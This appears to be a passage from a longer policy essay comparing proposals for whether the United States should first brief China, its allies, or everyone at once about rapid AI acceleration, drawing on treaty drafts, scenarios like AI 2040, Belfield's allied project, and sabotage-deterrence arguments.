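
Several researchers have written plans for how governments should handle dangerously fast AI progress. Most describe the treaty or institution governments should end up with, not who should be told first. But a plan that names founding members and lets other countries join later usually implies that the founders would be briefed first. Some plans start with the United States and China, and others with the United States and its allies.

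### Plans that leave the order open

Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper deals most directly with AI acceleration. They want countries to share incident reports and agree on norms for reporting early-warning indicators. They also want governments to clarify whether and how they would deter another actor from scaling up automated AI research, "potentially in collaboration with other countries". They don't say which countries, or whether allies or rivals should be told first.

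That phrase could describe a policy in which the United States and Europe deter China together, which means they have to talk before China hears anything, or one in which the United States and China restrain each other, which means those two have to talk early.

Chan and colleagues also propose that companies report on their automation to governments and outside auditors. A government that received an alarming report would still have to decide whether to pass it on. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare before an intelligence explosion because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking. The same reasoning applies to deciding whom to tell.

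*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any centralized project to build AI of human ability or better include a geopolitics division. The division would write response plans for events such as the theft of a model, a threat of military action or the discovery of unacceptable risks. It could also decide whether to brief allies before rivals, since a plan for the discovery of unacceptable risks would need to list the governments to notify.

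### Plans that start with the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would put the two rivals in charge. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI much smarter than humans would probably destroy humanity if anyone built it with current methods. They want to stop AI development before it produces systems that could automate AI research.

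The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with significant power or influence over AI could join later, though the drafters want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect nearly every other country to sign the agreement eventually, either to get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure or because of sanctions.

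The case for starting with China rests on two estimates. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, whereas if China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years. China's cooperation therefore matters more at the outset than any ally's. But a government with a six-month lead could consult its allies for a week before calling Beijing, so the estimates support making China a founding member but don't show that it should be told before the allies.

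The treaty would also impose strict rules on allied countries. It would ban the largest training runs and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university laboratory in Canada or a start-up in France could afford. The coalition would rely on its members' police and intelligence agencies to find existing chips. Allies who first saw these terms in a finished American-Chinese draft would have a stronger complaint than Japan had in 1971, because Washington would be asking them to enforce the rules as well as accept them.

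*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also begins with a deal between the United States and China. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains that an American president proposes joint regulation and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The two governments bring in everyone else "at some point" as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in exchange for a share of the benefits.

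Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself, considers this a nice gesture but not a necessity, because he thinks no other country can do much with AI. Yet the plan depends on controlling the supply of chips, and the most important factories are in Taiwan. He responds that the countries involved are either the two powers themselves or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman (2026), in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have real leverage and that the scenario treats them as peripheral. This is a good objection, because a Dutch company makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and a government that feels ignored can be slow to enforce rules made by others.

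Other accounts of the scenario give these countries more say. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the agreement should eventually include every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), quotes a rule under which a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, would judge which practices are unsafe. This rule would give allies some influence after they joined, but not over the original agreement.

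The same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, imagines what happens when Washington tells nobody. The leading American company has agreed to share only its released models with Britain's AI institute, so Britain doesn't see the dangerous ones. Allies learn the truth from a newspaper and are furious, and some join China in demanding a pause. The story is fiction, so it doesn't prove anything about how allies would behave, but the gap between released and unreleased models is real.

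In the podcast, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. New American regulations would be public, so allies and rivals would learn of them at the same time. They would also be more convincing than a private warning because they would cost American companies money.

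Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) puts allies second more explicitly. Sandia, which works on American nuclear weapons, wanted AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The paper recommends working with allies and partners if collaboration with China is impossible. That may be a sensible way to divide diplomatic effort, but an ally that Washington approaches only after Beijing refuses will know it was the second choice.

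The United States might need those allies fairly soon. Friedman notes that individual contributors to *AI 2040* gave its main plan a 3–15% chance of happening. They estimated about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If it collapsed, Washington would have to ask governments it had treated as observers for help.

### Belfield's case for an allied project

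The main argument for starting with allies comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies build the most advanced AI together. He rejects a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the risk of espionage. The allies would first agree on a pilot project, then run it, expand it, absorb competing projects and, last, make agreements with adversaries.

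Belfield compares private, purely national and allied projects on seven qualities. He judges the allied project the most legitimate, safe and peaceful, the least adversarial, and the least open to misuse. He ranks it second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility.

Belfield's argument about peace starts with a rival that believes it cannot win the race. It can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten coercion, such as cyberattacks, a blockade or strikes. It might turn to coercion if it fears that a single foreign leader will secretly decide to attack with advanced AI. Belfield argues that a rival would fear this less from a joint project, because it would be "hard to secretly persuade allies and companies" to go along, and some of them might refuse or reveal the plan.

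He gives two further reasons why a joint project would reassure a rival. First, partners would have to tell one another when a large training run would start, how long it would last, and what computing power and data it would use. They could pass some of this to the rival, along with edited safety test results. Second, the project would grow in visible steps, and the more the partners openly invested in it, the less likely it would be that one of them was hiding another project of the same size.

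### Whether an allied project would reassure a rival

Belfield is probably right that more participants make a secret harder to keep. At the invented leak rate used earlier, one government planning an attack for 30 days has a 14% chance of a leak, and ten governments have a 78% chance. But small groups can keep a secret, as the governments behind the Suez attack and AUKUS did.

The details of the proposal also weaken the safeguard. Belfield expects that allies would be "notified or consulted" while the United States made the decisions, and suggests putting the computing clusters on American soil under American security. An American president could then use the system in an attack without the allies' consent. Allies could protest or withdraw afterward, and that prospect might restrain a president, but it would not stop a surprise attack. An allied veto, like the one Britain received over the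 atomic bomb in 1943, would reassure a Chinese planner more.

A rival also has to see that the allies are restraining the project. Beijing might be calmer if it had good sources inside an allied project, like the spy East Germany had at NATO headquarters in 1983. Washington would try to remove those sources, so it would have to replace them with deliberate disclosures.

Belfield's argument also conflicts with an allies-first briefing in a more basic way. The briefing works only if the allies keep quiet until the rival is told, but his reassurance depends on allies being bad at keeping quiet. The state giving the warning can't rely on both, though it could promise its rival that it would disclose certain facts by a certain date.

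The opposite claim is that an allied project is itself bloc mobilization. Even if China believed that ten governments would never agree on a surprise attack, it might still expect them to shut it out of the most important technology of the century. Belfield accepts that his project would continue to deny China the best chips, that "adversaries could feel threatened", and that they would probably criticize the project as they criticize export controls. He also wants the project to have a clear lead, which would leave China with less hope of catching up and perhaps more reason to consider coercion.

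An allied project could make a sudden attack seem less likely to China but slow containment seem more likely. China's public reaction to AUKUS is some evidence that it fears containment more. The objection about bloc mobilization therefore seems stronger against a project that permanently excludes China than against a few days of allied talks followed by a call to Beijing.

Belfield's proposal also requires allies who trust the United States. Axios reported in June 2025 that President Trump's tariffs had alarmed governments that might otherwise have united to counter China, and had slowed discussion of doing so. It also noted that American chip controls depend on Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan agreeing to hurt their own companies' sales in China.

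Allies who feel left out have alternatives, though not very good ones. Belfield thinks they could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia in a project without the United States. He considers this a distant second best for them because the East Asian members depend on American protection against China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic, arguing that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models and needs to do so to protect its members' sovereignty.

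Forethought, a research group, discusses a harsher remedy in which middle powers could trade chips for access to American AI. They could also demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centers if Washington later cut them off. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. Still, excluding allies could do much more than offend them, because an ally that fears permanently losing access may want some way to threaten the United States.

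### Sabotage and the danger of waiting

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect threatened rivals to sabotage the leading project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. A rival might start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers. If every state knows this, none can safely make a bid for dominance. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

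The theory that states can deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage implies that delaying a rival's briefing could be dangerous, though it doesn't directly address the order of briefings. A rival that discovers both the acceleration and the secret allied talks about it may conclude that a bid for dominance has begun. It also has a reason to act quickly, because sabotage may stop working once the leader is far enough ahead.

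The timing and content of a notice could affect whether the rival attempts sabotage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders put the harm from American dominance at 100 and the harm from attempting sabotage, including American retaliation, at 20. If sabotage would reliably prevent dominance, it would seem worthwhile to them whenever they think the chance of dominance is above 20% (20 ÷ 100).

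| What Chinese leaders learn | Chance they give to American dominance | Does sabotage look worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Spies find hidden allied talks about the acceleration | 30% | Yes |
| Washington announces the acceleration and offers nothing else | 25% | Yes |
| Washington gives early notice and offers inspections or limits | 10% | No |

An early notice that only confirms how fast American AI is improving might do almost as much harm as silence. It would help more if it came with a limit on what the United States intended to do. Real leaders would also worry that sabotage might fail or start a war, which would make them slower to act.

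How much a delay matters depends on the pace of research. At twice the old pace, which METR estimated for Anthropic, a week's delay gives American companies time to make what used to be two weeks of progress before Beijing hears. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible, they would make ten weeks of progress. A short consultation with allies is therefore much easier to defend early in an acceleration than in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

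The theory's weak point is that sabotage deters only if states can see what their rivals are doing and roughly agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. A chip factory is hard to hide, but better research methods inside an existing data center are much easier to miss. If China's spies see little, silence might keep Beijing calm for a while but make the shock worse later. If they see a lot, Beijing would learn little about the technology from a formal notice, but it would learn something about American intentions.

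China is likely to confuse a peaceful allies-first warning with the start of a sabotage campaign, because some American strategists favor sabotage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the alternatives that *AI 2040* considers, including a Plan B in which the United States sabotages foreign projects to gain time. An American government following Plan B would also brief trusted allies and hide its intentions from China, so Beijing could not tell the two apart in the opening days.

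*AI 2040* uses the threat of destroying data centers to protect an agreement. Kokotajlo wants those built after a deal to be destroyed if the deal breaks down, so that a renewed race would start from roughly the same point as before. Mowshowitz calls this a version of the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but here both governments would accept the arrangement in advance, so neither would have to guess whether the other was about to strike.

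### The assumptions behind each order

The plans disagree about which government to approach first largely because they assume different things about speed, leaks and trust.

| Order | Speed | Leaks | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China first | Acceleration leaves too little time to settle terms with allies beforehand | Allies won't discover the talks, or will forgive them | Inspections can replace trust between rivals, and allies will accept terms they did not write |
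| Allies first | A delay of days or weeks gives the rival no urgent reason to act | Allies can keep the secret until the rival hears | Allies believe the evidence, and the rival believes their talks are defensive |
| All together | Governments can respond well without private talks beforehand | Leaks hardly matter, because there is little time for them | Allies will give up their head start, and the rival will believe a notice with few details |

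The plans that start with China handle distrust between the rivals best, but only after the deal is working. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centers could be ready in one to two years, so a first warning would have to persuade Beijing without it. Some groundwork exists. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* reports that Chinese and American experts have continued to discuss loss of control and confidence-building measures in unofficial meetings. A Townhall column published during the Beijing summit of May 2026 called for each president to name an official to handle shared AI risks, which would mean a warning at least reached someone who was expecting it.

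Allies-first plans need time, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests gaining it by extending the American lead over China, which would also increase American leverage in negotiations. That could give Washington time to consult allies. But under the sabotage theory, a rival would try to prevent a longer lead, so the time gained might be less safe than it appears. The paper also recommends faster work on verification technology, which would help with any of the three briefing orders.

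Telling everyone at the same time fits the reporting norms that Chan and colleagues want, and Britain showed that a broad discussion of risk is possible when it invited China to the Bletchley summit. Political conditions have worsened since then. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an administration that has attacked other countries and international organizations for seeking to coordinate AI governance. Washington could send the same message to 40 capitals at once without those organizations, but it would need somebody to answer the questions that followed.

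A government has little control over some of these assumptions, such as how fast AI research accelerates, but it can change others by arranging inspections, briefing fewer allies or setting a date for telling the rival. Bohr's proposal to approach Moscow before the atomic bomb was ready similarly depended on the judgment that governments can discuss rules more easily while the outcome is uncertain than after one of them has a decisive lead.
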